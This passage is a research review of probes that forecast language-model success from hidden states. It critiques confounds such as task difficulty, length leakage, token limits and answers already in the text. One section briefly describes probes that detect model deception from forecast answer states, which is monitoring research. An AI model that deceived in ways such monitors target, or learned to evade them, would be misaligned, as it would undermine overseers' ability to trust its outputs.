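Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict a yes-or-no outcome for each problem. For mathematics, the outcome was either whether the greedy answer was correct or whether the most common of five sampled answers was correct. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it was whether at least one of five programs was correct. The mathematics AUROCs selected here are averages over three datasets: MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and AIME-2025 (30 hard competition problems).

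| Model | Outcome | Probe | TF-IDF | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | maths, greedy | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | maths, greedy | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | maths, greedy | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | maths, majority of five | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | code, any of five | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | code, any of five | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

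The probe usually outperforms the text baselines, and clearly does so for the two mathematics models. But for the greedy answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, counting the words in the question works better than the probe, and for the DeepSeek model on code, so does TF-IDF, which uses word frequencies. The highest AUROC in the table, 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, is only 0.05 above the TF-IDF result.

The averages also include scores from very small samples. By majority vote, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved one of the 30 AIME-2025 problems, so one of the three AUROCs behind its 0.85 average depends entirely on how the probe ranked that problem against the other 29. Its AUROCs of 0.844 on MATH and 0.762 on GSM8K are much more reliable.

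### Does longer reasoning make success harder to forecast?

For GPT-OSS, the average AUROC of the linear probe fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, even though the model solved more problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes the signal harder to read from the prompt. The results for each dataset give a more mixed picture:

| Dataset | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
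|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME-2025 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

At high effort, GPT-OSS solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUROC of 0.375 depends on just two failures. The probe correctly ordered 21 of the 56 pairs of one success and one failure. Without AIME, the average would fall only from 0.81 to 0.77.

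The same two failures explain a second finding, that a small neural network recovers much of the lost signal, with an average AUROC of 0.76 at high effort. The network scored 0.858 on AIME, but its scores on MATH (0.823) and GSM8K (0.610) were lower than the linear probe's.

The AMC results are better evidence for a decline, because the test set has almost 3,000 problems. There is also a decline on GSM8K, but not on MATH. Longer reasoning thus seems to make success harder to forecast on some datasets, but by less than the headline figures suggest. A decline would not be surprising, since the result of a long chain of reasoning depends on a lot of computation the model has not yet done when it finishes reading the prompt.

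### BERT as the text reader

Question length and TF-IDF are weak baselines. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) used BERT as a baseline instead. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve mathematics problems step by step at temperature 0, then trained a classifier on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the final answer would be correct. This classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. For each model and dataset, they used 10,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems, half of which the model had solved, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

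| Problems | Llama: hidden state | Llama: BERT | Mistral: hidden state | Mistral: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 60.0% | 53.5% | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Chinese school exams | 69.1% | 66.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% |

Predictions from the hidden state were more accurate in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance. The results for Llama are more reliable than those for Mistral, because human annotators marked Llama's test answers, while GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, marked Mistral's. The two ways of marking agreed on 91% to 95% of Llama's answers.

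Afzal and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about intermediate calculations that BERT cannot extract from the text. But Llama-3.1-8B is far larger than BERT and was trained on far more mathematics, so its states may just better reflect how hard a problem is. To separate these explanations, a researcher could train another large language model to predict Llama's success from the question alone. If that model predicted as accurately as the probe, there would be no need to suppose that Llama had begun to calculate.

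The classifier may also be partly predicting whether a solution will be long, because the team stopped every answer at 512 tokens. Llama's answers to the Olympiad problems averaged 402 tokens, so some were probably cut off before reaching a conclusion. Those answers count as failures even if the reasoning was sound.

### Removing the effect of prompt length

A researcher can remove a suspected confound from the hidden states and check whether the probe still works, instead of training a rival predictor on the text. Di Cicco (2026) did this for prompt length in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 attempted 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, and its first program passed the tests on 178 of them. A linear probe on the state at the last prompt token predicted these outcomes with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits into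 training and test tasks. A predictor that used only the number of tokens in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.657, so prompt length could have accounted for part of the probe's score.

The method, called residualization, has three steps:

1. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, use the training tasks to fit a straight line that predicts it from the prompt's length L: predicted h_j = a_j + b_j·L.
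2. Subtract the prediction, which leaves the residual r_j = h_j − (a_j + b_j·L). Do the same for the test tasks, with the lines from the training tasks.
3. Train and test the probe on the residuals instead of the original numbers.

Suppose that one of the numbers follows the line 1.0 + 0.002·L. For a prompt of 500 tokens the line predicts 2.0, so an actual value of 2.3 leaves a residual of 0.3. For a prompt of 1,500 tokens it predicts 4.0, so an actual value of 3.6 leaves −0.4. The longer prompt had the higher original value but has the lower residual. On the training tasks, every residual has zero correlation with length, and so does any weighted sum of residuals, because

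Cov(w·r, L) = Σ w_j·Cov(r_j, L) = 0.

The probe's score before the sigmoid is such a weighted sum plus a constant, so the probe can no longer use the linear effect of length. Its AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842.

Curved effects of length can survive this procedure. Suppose one number in the state equals the square of the prompt's length. For prompts of length 1, 2 and 3 (in hundreds of tokens), that number is 1, 4 and 9. Subtracting the best straight-line fit leaves residuals of 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33, which still distinguish the medium-length prompt from the other two. To test whether such effects could matter, Di Cicco trained three nonlinear models on length alone. None scored above 0.657, so prompt length in any form is very unlikely to explain an AUROC of 0.842.

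The more serious problem is that length is only one aspect of difficulty. The tasks range from easy to hard, and a short problem may require a difficult algorithm. A probe that detected the topic or the difficulty tier would keep most of its score after residualization. Length is also a weak baseline on this benchmark. For three small models on LiveCodeBench, Lugoloobi and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.64 for question length but 0.83 to 0.86 for TF-IDF. The models and scoring rule were different, but these results suggest word frequencies alone might come close to 0.842 here too. The effect of the 1,024-token limit on each program also remains.

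A researcher could add the difficulty tier, the topic or a TF-IDF prediction to the regression, but residualization can only remove the effects of variables that somebody has measured. If longer specifications do make tasks harder for the model, removing the effect of length also removes information that is useful for forecasting. The drop of 0.039 therefore does not measure how much of the original score was spurious.

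The sample of 444 tasks is also small. Di Cicco gives an interval of ±0.008 around 0.881, but this reflects only the variation between random splits of those tasks. A standard formula for 178 successes and 266 failures gives about ±0.035, though the lead over length remains with either interval.

### A direction learned from trivia

A probe may also rely on peculiarities of its dataset that nobody thought to measure. To guard against this, researchers can train it on one kind of question and test it on another. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did so with six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, all at temperature 0. Their probe has no fitted weights. They averaged the hidden states at the end of questions that the model went on to answer correctly (μ_true) and did the same for the other questions (μ_false). The difference between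 these averages gives a direction, w = μ_true − μ_false, and each new question gets the score

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score measures how far along the direction a state lies.

They computed the direction from TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, and tested it on five other datasets. For comparison, they trained two classifiers, logistic regression and the more flexible XGBoost, on embeddings of the questions, with the same TriviaQA results as labels. Each embedding is a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model produces to represent a question's meaning. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

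| Test questions | Direction from hidden states | Logistic regression on text | XGBoost on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.83–0.90 |
| Which country is a city in? | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.61–0.67 |
| When was a person born? | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Which country won an Olympic gold? | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.38–0.51 |
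| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.53–0.56 |

On new trivia questions, XGBoost, which reads the question text, beat the linear probe on hidden states for all six models. An operator whose questions resembled the training data would therefore have done better with XGBoost, at least compared with a probe this simple. The order reversed on the next four datasets. The probe beat logistic regression in 23 of 24 comparisons, losing only for Qwen 2.5 7B on Olympic medals, where it scored 0.586 and logistic regression scored 0.622.

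The models' stated confidence usually predicted success less well than the direction did. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception on arithmetic, where its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the direction.

This transfer rules out the explanation that the probe learned only which styles of trivia question tend to be easy, because the questions about cities differ little except in the city's name. The direction must reflect something about the city itself or about the model's knowledge of it.

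However, a probe that transfers across datasets may still be measuring question difficulty, because difficulty can transfer too. For example, the probe may be detecting how famous a question's subject is. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues examined the birth-year questions for Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores concerned Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Famous names occur often in almost any large collection of text, so most models will know more about them. A direction that measured how familiar a name is would transfer from trivia to cities and people, but it would capture little that is specific to one model. A baseline that used each city's population or the length of each person's encyclopedia entry could test this.

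Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions. The team counted these replies as wrong, and the questions that drew them had the lowest probe scores. Part of the AUROC may therefore come from predicting when the model will decline to answer rather than when it will answer wrongly.

Despite the poor result on GSM8K, the states do contain information about success on word problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe on GSM8K itself for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and obtained an AUROC of 0.777, while the trivia direction reached 0.601 for the same model. The prompts and the type of probe differed, but the gap is large. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that the directions from their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, except for a few pairs such as cities and people. The models therefore seem to have no single direction that represents future success on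 every kind of task.

Probes can transfer poorly even between two sets of mathematics problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues found good transfer for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.794 on MATH, compared with 0.846 for one trained on MATH. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long chains of reasoning, the corresponding scores were 0.589 and 0.739. That model's MATH-trained probe scored 0.515 on GSM8K, almost at chance.

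### Refusals, formats and wrong choices

Probes can also forecast features of a model's output other than success. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict several such features. In one test, the model read a multiple-choice question that the researchers had cut to two options, wrote an explanation and then chose an answer. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted the model's eventual choice more accurately than chance on all eight datasets, and with 88% accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions.

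They then allowed each probe to stay silent when it was unsure. On a separate set of cases, they looked for the lowest confidence threshold above which the probe was right at least 90% of the time, and used its predictions only above that threshold. If no threshold worked, the probe made no predictions at all. How often the probes could speak varied greatly:

- **Refusals and abstentions.** The probes made predictions for 83% of a set of harmful and harmless requests, and for 44% and 15% of two sets that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions. More than 90% of these predictions were correct.
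- **Format errors.** Probes could tell in advance whether the model would fail to write exactly three bullet points. Failures to produce a required JSON structure were harder to predict. On two of three datasets the probes covered just over 8% of cases or more, with at least 84% accuracy, and on the third they stayed silent.
- **Low confidence.** The probes typically covered only about 4% of cases.
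- **Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.** Accuracy was close to chance.

Refusals are the easiest of these to explain. Whether a request is harmful is largely clear from its text, so a good text classifier might forecast refusals as well as a probe.

The failure on wrong answers is more surprising, given the results on trivia. Ashok and May suggest that the model would need knowledge it lacks to recognise its mistakes. The format may also contribute. If A is correct half the time, knowing that the model will choose A doesn't help predict whether it will be wrong, so the probe needs some sign that the choice is doubtful.

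Lucky guesses weaken even that sign, which is why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions. But guessing alone cannot reduce a good probe to chance. Suppose a model knows the answer to 70 of 100 questions and guesses on the rest, getting 15 right. A probe that perfectly separated the known questions from the others would still have an AUROC of 0.91. The states must also have lacked information about whether the model would succeed, or held it in a form that a linear probe could not use. Afzal and colleagues also got their lowest accuracy on the multiple-choice dataset, for both models.

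Ashok and May also report that the probes do worse when the model's output is longer. The correlation they report between output length and accuracy is only −6.1%, which is weak evidence that long answers are harder to forecast.

### Forecasting the answer's hidden states

The probes described so far predict a label directly from the prompt. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) first forecast the hidden states that the model will have while it writes its answer, and then apply a probe to the forecast. They sampled four answers from Qwen3.5-9B, at temperature 1, to each of 500,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each answer and trained several predictors to forecast this average from the states over the prompt.

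A linear predictor that used only the last token of the prompt accounted for 78% of the variation between new prompts in the average answer state (R² = 0.784). A neural network that used states from the whole prompt reached an R² of 0.881. On WeirdChat, a dataset of prompts chosen to provoke unusual behaviour, a network trained only on the ordinary conversations reached 0.731.

To test whether the forecasts were useful, He and Jiralerspong trained probes on real answer states to detect behaviours such as deception, using labels from GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model. They then ran these probes on the forecast states and compared the results with those of a direct probe, which predicts the behaviour from the prompt's states without forecasting an answer. The neural network's forecasts were better than the direct probe at picking out the rare positive cases in all four groups of behaviour, although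 some of the gains were small. Measured by AUROC, at least one of the four forecasting methods beat the direct probe in each group, but it was a different method each time.

The predictor computes its forecast from the prompt's states, so the forecast can't contain information that those states lack. The gain more likely comes from training data. The predictor of answer states was trained on 500,000 prompts that needed no behaviour labels, while the WeirdChat training set had only 1,596 prompts. The intermediate step may put the information into a form that a simple probe can learn to use from few examples.

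The methods give all four answers to a prompt the same score, so these are still task-level forecasts. Two of the methods also estimate how much the answers to a prompt will vary. For Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary conversations, the better method's estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.829 with the actual variation. A prompt's hidden states can therefore indicate that attempts will differ widely, though not how any one of them will turn out. For Google's Gemma 4, however, the same method's correlation was close to zero.

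Task success was not among the behaviours in this study. The approach might work equally well for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but the average of an answer's states mostly reflects the answer's topic and style, so a single wrong step in a calculation might barely change that average.

### This model's difficulty or any model's

A forecast of one model's success may rest on features that make a task hard for every model. He and Jiralerspong trained a neural network to forecast one model's answer states from the hidden states of a different, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it read each prompt. With 100,000 training prompts, the network reached an R² of 0.806 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.856 when it used Qwen3.5's own states. For Gemma 4, the figures were 0.819 and 0.846. Most of what the network could forecast was therefore predictable from the states of a model that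 did not write the answer.

This evidence concerns the general content of answers, which the prompt largely determines, whereas success may depend more on the individual model. The most direct evidence on success still comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who trained two models to predict each other's successes and found that only a small part of the signal was specific to one model. The AMC results also suggest that some of the signal is model-specific, since a probe trained on the model's own results beat human difficulty scores, but those scores come from students, who are less like the model than another language model would be.

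A probe on the prompt can support the claim that a model will solve one task more often than another. If the probe also beats a good predictor that sees only the text, the hidden states have improved the forecast. Part of the forecast is often specific to the model, but to claim this, a researcher should run the same probe on another model's states and report the difference. In Kadavath's experiment, that difference was at most 0.026.

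## Probes read partway through a single attempt

Once a model starts writing, its hidden states can reflect the course of that attempt as well as the question. In the simplest design, the model attempts each task once, the researcher records the hidden state after the first t tokens of reasoning, and a probe uses that state to predict whether the final answer will be correct. But with one attempt per task, even a probe with a very high AUROC may only be detecting how hard each task is. The researcher must also choose when to read the state, and several natural choices reveal the outcome.

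### Four tokens into a maths problem

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested how early such a signal appears. The dataset contained 750 easy MATH problems (levels 1 and 2 of the benchmark's five difficulty levels) and 750 hard ones (levels 4 and 5). Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, attempted each problem once, with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 new tokens. It solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones.

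David read the hidden states of the last four tokens at ten points between token 4 and token 512, compressed them to at most 128 numbers, and trained a logistic regression on 80% of the problems. On the remaining 20%, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens and stayed around 0.8 for roughly the first hundred tokens. David concludes that the model's assessment of its own success emerges within a few tokens.

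David compared the probe with two predictors that need no hidden states: the length of the text so far and the entropy of the next token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Together they reached an AUROC of 0.59 at t = 8, more than 0.21 below the probe. These are weak baselines, because all the traces have the same length so far at a given t, and entropy describes only a single upcoming token.

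The difficulty group is a much stronger baseline. Easy problems make up 72.6% of the model's successes, and hard problems make up 82.0% of its failures. A predictor that uses only the group has an AUROC of about 0.77, the average of these two shares. A label available before the model started therefore accounts for most of the gap between chance and 0.84.

The probe did detect more than whether a problem was in the easy or hard group. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, and by t = 32 they were 0.84 and 0.76. But splitting problems into two groups controls for difficulty only coarsely, because difficulty still varies widely within each group. Suppose the hard group had equal numbers of level-4 and level-5 problems, and the model solved 50% of the level-4 problems and 14% of the level-5 ones, or 32% overall. A predictor that used only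 the level would then have an AUROC of 0.71 within that group, almost as high as the probe's 0.72 after four tokens. Problems at the same level also differ in topic, and some that are easy for students are hard for the model. The test groups are also small, with about 150 problems each and only about 22 failures in the easy group.

Decoding was greedy, so the prompt had already determined the four tokens, which raises a further doubt about what they contributed. A probe on the last token of the prompt would have shown whether reading the four tokens helped, but David reports none. Bulut reconstructed the probe for another model, and the probe's AUROC was close to chance when comparing attempts at the same problem.

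A later study, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), found a similar early signal. A probe on the first step of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.787, 98% of what the same method achieved with the full trace. The paper interprets this as early knowledge of whether the reasoning will succeed. A probe that detected only the question's difficulty would show the same pattern, because difficulty is available from the start and the rest of the trace would add little information about it. The paper compares the probe with a TF-IDF classifier trained on the text of the first step, but the hidden state also reflects the question, so any advantage over that classifier could come from the question alone.

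### The answer is already in the text

A probe read partway through an attempt can forecast success only if the model has not yet given its answer. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, checked whether this condition held in his own experiment. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same layers four times for every token. It answered logic questions that gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin prompted it to end with a line marked "FINAL ANSWER" and cut the text just before that line.

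On 680 questions, a baseline that used the text's length and the model's confidence in its tokens had an AUROC of 0.652. Adding the hidden states raised this to 0.763. Earlier versions of the paper called the test "strictly pre-answer".

Kirin then audited 1,557 answers to 510 of the questions, excluding those without a readable final choice. In 871 (56%), the model had stated the correct conclusion before the cut. In one example, the model had to decide whether a valve was closed. It reasoned that an open valve would mean rain and that it was not raining, then wrote that "the valve is closed" was true before starting the final-answer line. A probe that reads up to that line can check a conclusion the model has already written. The cut also sometimes fell too early, because the model often wrote an empty "FINAL ANSWER:" template before reasoning.

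A probe's AUROC can rise sharply at the end of the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, reports AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.68 for predicting the model's decision at 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning. These were statistically indistinguishable from the 0.631 of a text-only baseline. At the end of the reasoning, the AUROC was 0.976. Averaging the four scores would suggest a moderately good forecast, even though nearly all of the signal appeared at the end.

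Researchers can search for the first place where an answer appears. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a study of how one model's reasoning helps another, does this in two ways. For competition problems with integer answers, a program looks for the correct number standing alone in the text. For multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, a separate language model finds the earliest segment that states the complete correct answer. The researchers checked 50 of its judgements on each dataset by hand. These methods work well for detecting leaks of the correct answer, but a wrong answer can reveal the outcome just as easily, so a study of success also has to search for wrong answers.

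### The correct answer decides where the text stops

Cutting the text where the correct answer first appears creates a different problem, because the position of the cut then depends on the label. In an early test on GSM8K, Kirin cut the text where the correct number first appeared, or at the final-answer marker if the model wrote that earlier. This kept the correct number out of the probe's input, but the same number also determined whether the attempt counted as a success.

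In the counting problem, where the correct answer is 400, a successful attempt might contain the line "301 + 99 = 400", and the rule would cut the text just after the equals sign. A failed attempt that ends at 301 never contains 400, so the rule would keep its text up to the final-answer marker. A probe could then separate the two by detecting whether the text stops in the middle of an equation, without any information about the quality of the reasoning.

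This leak can also affect baselines that use no hidden states. Kirin's baseline for GSM8K included the length of the text before the cut, and that length also depended on the label. The baseline's AUROC of 0.731 and the gain of 0.066 from adding hidden states are therefore hard to interpret. A valid rule must place the cut without using the correct answer, for example after a fixed number of tokens.

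### The label depends on the token limit

A token limit can turn sound but unfinished answers into failures, as may have happened in the study by Afzal and colleagues. Kirin found a large effect when he repeated the GSM8K test on 600 other problems. With the original limit of 224 new tokens, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the scoring program could read were correct. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the second leaves out unreadable answers, but the gap shows that many of the original failures were unfinished answers.

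A probe trained on such labels can score well by predicting how long the answer will be, and even the first word helps somewhat with that prediction. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) examined reasoning models on GSM8K, where most traces begin with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer on average. The difference persisted when the researchers made the model reason through each question four times, once with each opening word, so the opening itself affects the length.

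In David's experiment, 566 of the 1,500 traces were still unfinished at t = 512, when they reached the token limit. David does not say how these were scored. If all 566 counted as failures, they would make up about nine tenths of the roughly 620 failures that the model's success rates imply. The AUROC of 0.84 could then largely reflect how well the probe predicts whether the model will finish in time.

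That would still be a useful forecast for an operator who imposes the same limit, but it would be less informative about whether the reasoning was sound, and the probe might fail under a different limit. The limit affects some models far more than others. On a set of MATH problems that excluded those solved almost immediately, Bulut found that Ministral-3, a small reasoning model, solved none with 1,024 tokens but 79% with 8,192, while Gemma-4 E4B stayed at 10% to 12%. Reporting unfinished attempts separately from wrong answers would show which kind of failure a probe predicts.

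### A quarter of the way through

Testing a predictor at the same relative position in attempts of different lengths, such as 25% of the way through, can reveal each attempt's final length, which isn't known while the attempt is running. The predictor reads an 8-step attempt after step 2 and a 40-step attempt after step 10, so it can multiply the number of steps it has seen by four to get the final length, which often correlates with failure.

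Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt Automata, a published failure predictor for agents, and used it to measure the effect. Automata uses the agent's actions rather than its hidden states, but the timing problem is the same. On programming tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% checkpoint and 0.566 at a fixed step covering a similar amount of each run. Predicting from the final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614, so most of the 25% checkpoint's apparent advantage probably came from the leaked length.

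Hidden states can leak length in the same way, because they contain information about token position. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify which tenth of a reasoning trace a hidden state came from. Their best probe, for Qwen3-4B, was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only 21.2% of the time on traces longer than 16,000 tokens. They caution that the probes may rely on token position and typical trace length rather than on progress towards a solution. When a probe is tested at relative checkpoints, token position alone reveals how long the attempt will be.

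*Why2Speak* also places its checkpoints at fractions of the finished reasoning. The leak can't have helped its probe much before the end, since the probe did no better than the text baseline at the first three checkpoints.

### Short attempts drop out

Fixed checkpoints avoid that leak but create a selection problem. An attempt that ends after 100 tokens has no hidden state at token 256, so later checkpoints include only the longer attempts. In David's study, the attempts that remained came mostly from hard problems, and a larger share of them had failed.

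The probe's overall performance declined at later checkpoints, which David attributes to the change in the sample rather than to a weakening signal. Within each difficulty group, the probe's accuracy was almost constant. A change in the sample can lower AUROC even when the predictor stays the same. For example, a predictor that uses only the difficulty group has an AUROC of 0.77 on the full set, but it would have an AUROC of 0.5 if only hard problems remained.

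To compare checkpoints fairly, researchers can test all of them on the same attempts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this with 63,657 agent runs that all lasted at least ten steps. In a similar check on long traces, David found that the AUROC at early checkpoints remained above 0.84. Using the same attempts removes the effect of some ending before the later checkpoints, but it selects attempts by how long they will last, which an operator can't know at the start. Accuracy across all running attempts may therefore be different.

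### Checking an answer the model has written

Reasoning models often write down an answer and then continue, either to check it or to try another method. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether these intermediate answers were correct. They split each reasoning trace into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then merged chunks until each one contained an answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled each answer as right or wrong by comparing it with the correct one, and the probe predicted this label from the hidden state at the end of the chunk. The probes could include a hidden layer, but a linear probe often performed best in the search over settings.

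The tests covered six models and four datasets. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.84 on MATH but only 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, it was above 0.9 on AIME competition problems, although that test contained only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems.

These probes check answers that the model has already written, so they can save tokens by showing when to stop. Zhang and colleagues stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first answer that the probe scored above 0.85, which saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy on MATH only from 88.6% to 88.2%. But detecting an error in a written answer is not evidence that the error was predictable before the model made it. Nor does it establish that the attempt will fail, because the model may go on to correct the answer.

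A probe that reads a complete answer can still make a forecast if it predicts something that hasn't happened yet. Levy and colleagues, for example, used a finished attempt to predict whether new attempts would give the same answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a probe could predict the correctness of an intermediate answer from earlier in its chunk. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the probe's best accuracy was 79%. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower at 10% of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower halfway through and 5 points lower at 95%. They conclude that the hidden states contain information about answers the model has not yet written.

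The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. About 77% of the model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, so always guessing "correct" would be about as accurate as the probe at its best. The probe was also trained with class weights to counter this imbalance, which makes accuracy a poor measure of what it learned. The paper's plot of AUROC rises towards the end of the chunk, but it gives positions as percentages of the chunk's final length, which isn't known until the chunk is finished.

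The test traces averaged almost seven intermediate answers per problem, so most chunks began after the model had written at least one answer, and many only checked that answer. The hidden state at the start of such a chunk can reflect the earlier answer. A cleaner test would use only the text before the first answer, as Kirin's later experiments do.

### Decoding an answer before the model writes it

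Researchers can also train a probe to predict which answer the model will give. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on four-option multiple-choice questions. Ordinary linear probes on single tokens performed close to chance. The successful probes used attention to combine the hidden states of all tokens up to that point, and learned how much weight to give each one.

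The probes' accuracy early in the reasoning depended on the questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, they identified the model's eventual answer with high accuracy from the start. For one question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of over 90% immediately after the prompt, and that probability hardly changed while the model went through the options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy began near chance and rose gradually.

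Boppana and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning and prompted the model to answer at once. On MMLU-Redux, this also revealed the eventual answer early. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) used a similar method and found that the answer often stopped changing well before the reasoning ended. But early answers can change. On a question about Python, the probe in *Reasoning Theater* first predicted an answer that was correct for Python 2, then switched once the model's reasoning took into account that the question was about Python 3.

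As a text-reading baseline, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning so far and report whether the model had settled on an answer. They let Gemini reply that there was not enough evidence, to discourage it from solving the question itself. This makes sense for finding out when the text reveals the answer, but it makes Gemini a weak baseline for forecasting, because on easy questions a strong model that answered for itself would probably choose the same option as DeepSeek-R1 most of the time.

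As in Ashok and May's multiple-choice tests, forecasting which option the model will choose is not enough to forecast whether that option is correct.

An answer that a probe can decode may not be the model's final one. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied reasoning that mentions several candidates before choosing one. They used attempts in which Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate before mentioning the correct answer, which it later reached, and read its hidden state just before it first named a wrong candidate. On these states, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would name and another to predict its final answer. The next-candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time (23.4% by chance), while the final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time (18.6% by chance).

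In the same task, a probe could identify the final answer 18.2% of the time from 16 tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, and 85.7% of the time from one token before. Cutting the text immediately before an answer therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe's prediction is a forecast, because the model's state at that point may already encode the next word. A probe for success could then be detecting a wrong number that the model is about to write.

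The pattern reversed for Qwen3-8B reasoning about MMLU questions, where Han and colleagues found the final answer easier to decode than the next candidate. They changed the model, task, positions and type of probe together, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. Probing several tokens before the first candidate would guard against a probe that only reads the next word, but in a case like this the hidden state may contain the final answer long before the text does.

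## Comparing several attempts at the same task

When a model attempts the same problem many times, the problem's difficulty doesn't change, so a probe that ranks the successes above the failures must be using something about the attempts themselves. This comparison requires many attempts, because only problems with both successes and failures can be used. In one of the tests below, Bulut started with 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems, and only 22 had a usable mix.

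### What the other attempts reveal

Repeated attempts also show how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts success. Bulut took 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems and scored each answer by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was either 0 or 1. Even so, the scores had an AUROC of 0.873. On 64 questions from GPQA-Diamond, which Llama-3.3-70B had answered 256 times each, the same method reached 0.917. These questions have four options, so lucky guesses should make it more difficult to distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

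This predictor uses neither the question nor the answer, yet its AUROC falls within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut cites for published probes on reasoning. Difficulty alone could therefore produce an AUROC in that range. This doesn't establish that it did so in any given study, because those studies used other models and problems.

### A test with its analysis fixed in advance

Bulut also tested whether signals from early in an attempt improve on a difficulty baseline. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, attempted 89 MATH problems once each, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. Bulut preregistered the analysis, writing it down before evaluating it on the 17 problems set aside for testing.

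The baseline predictor used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five counts from its text and the identity of the model. The second predictor added fifteen statistics from the first 512 tokens, such as the average entropy of the next-token probabilities and how much the hidden state changed from one token to the next. On 33 test attempts, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85. The criterion for success required the 95% interval for the gain to exclude zero, but the interval ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the result did not meet it.

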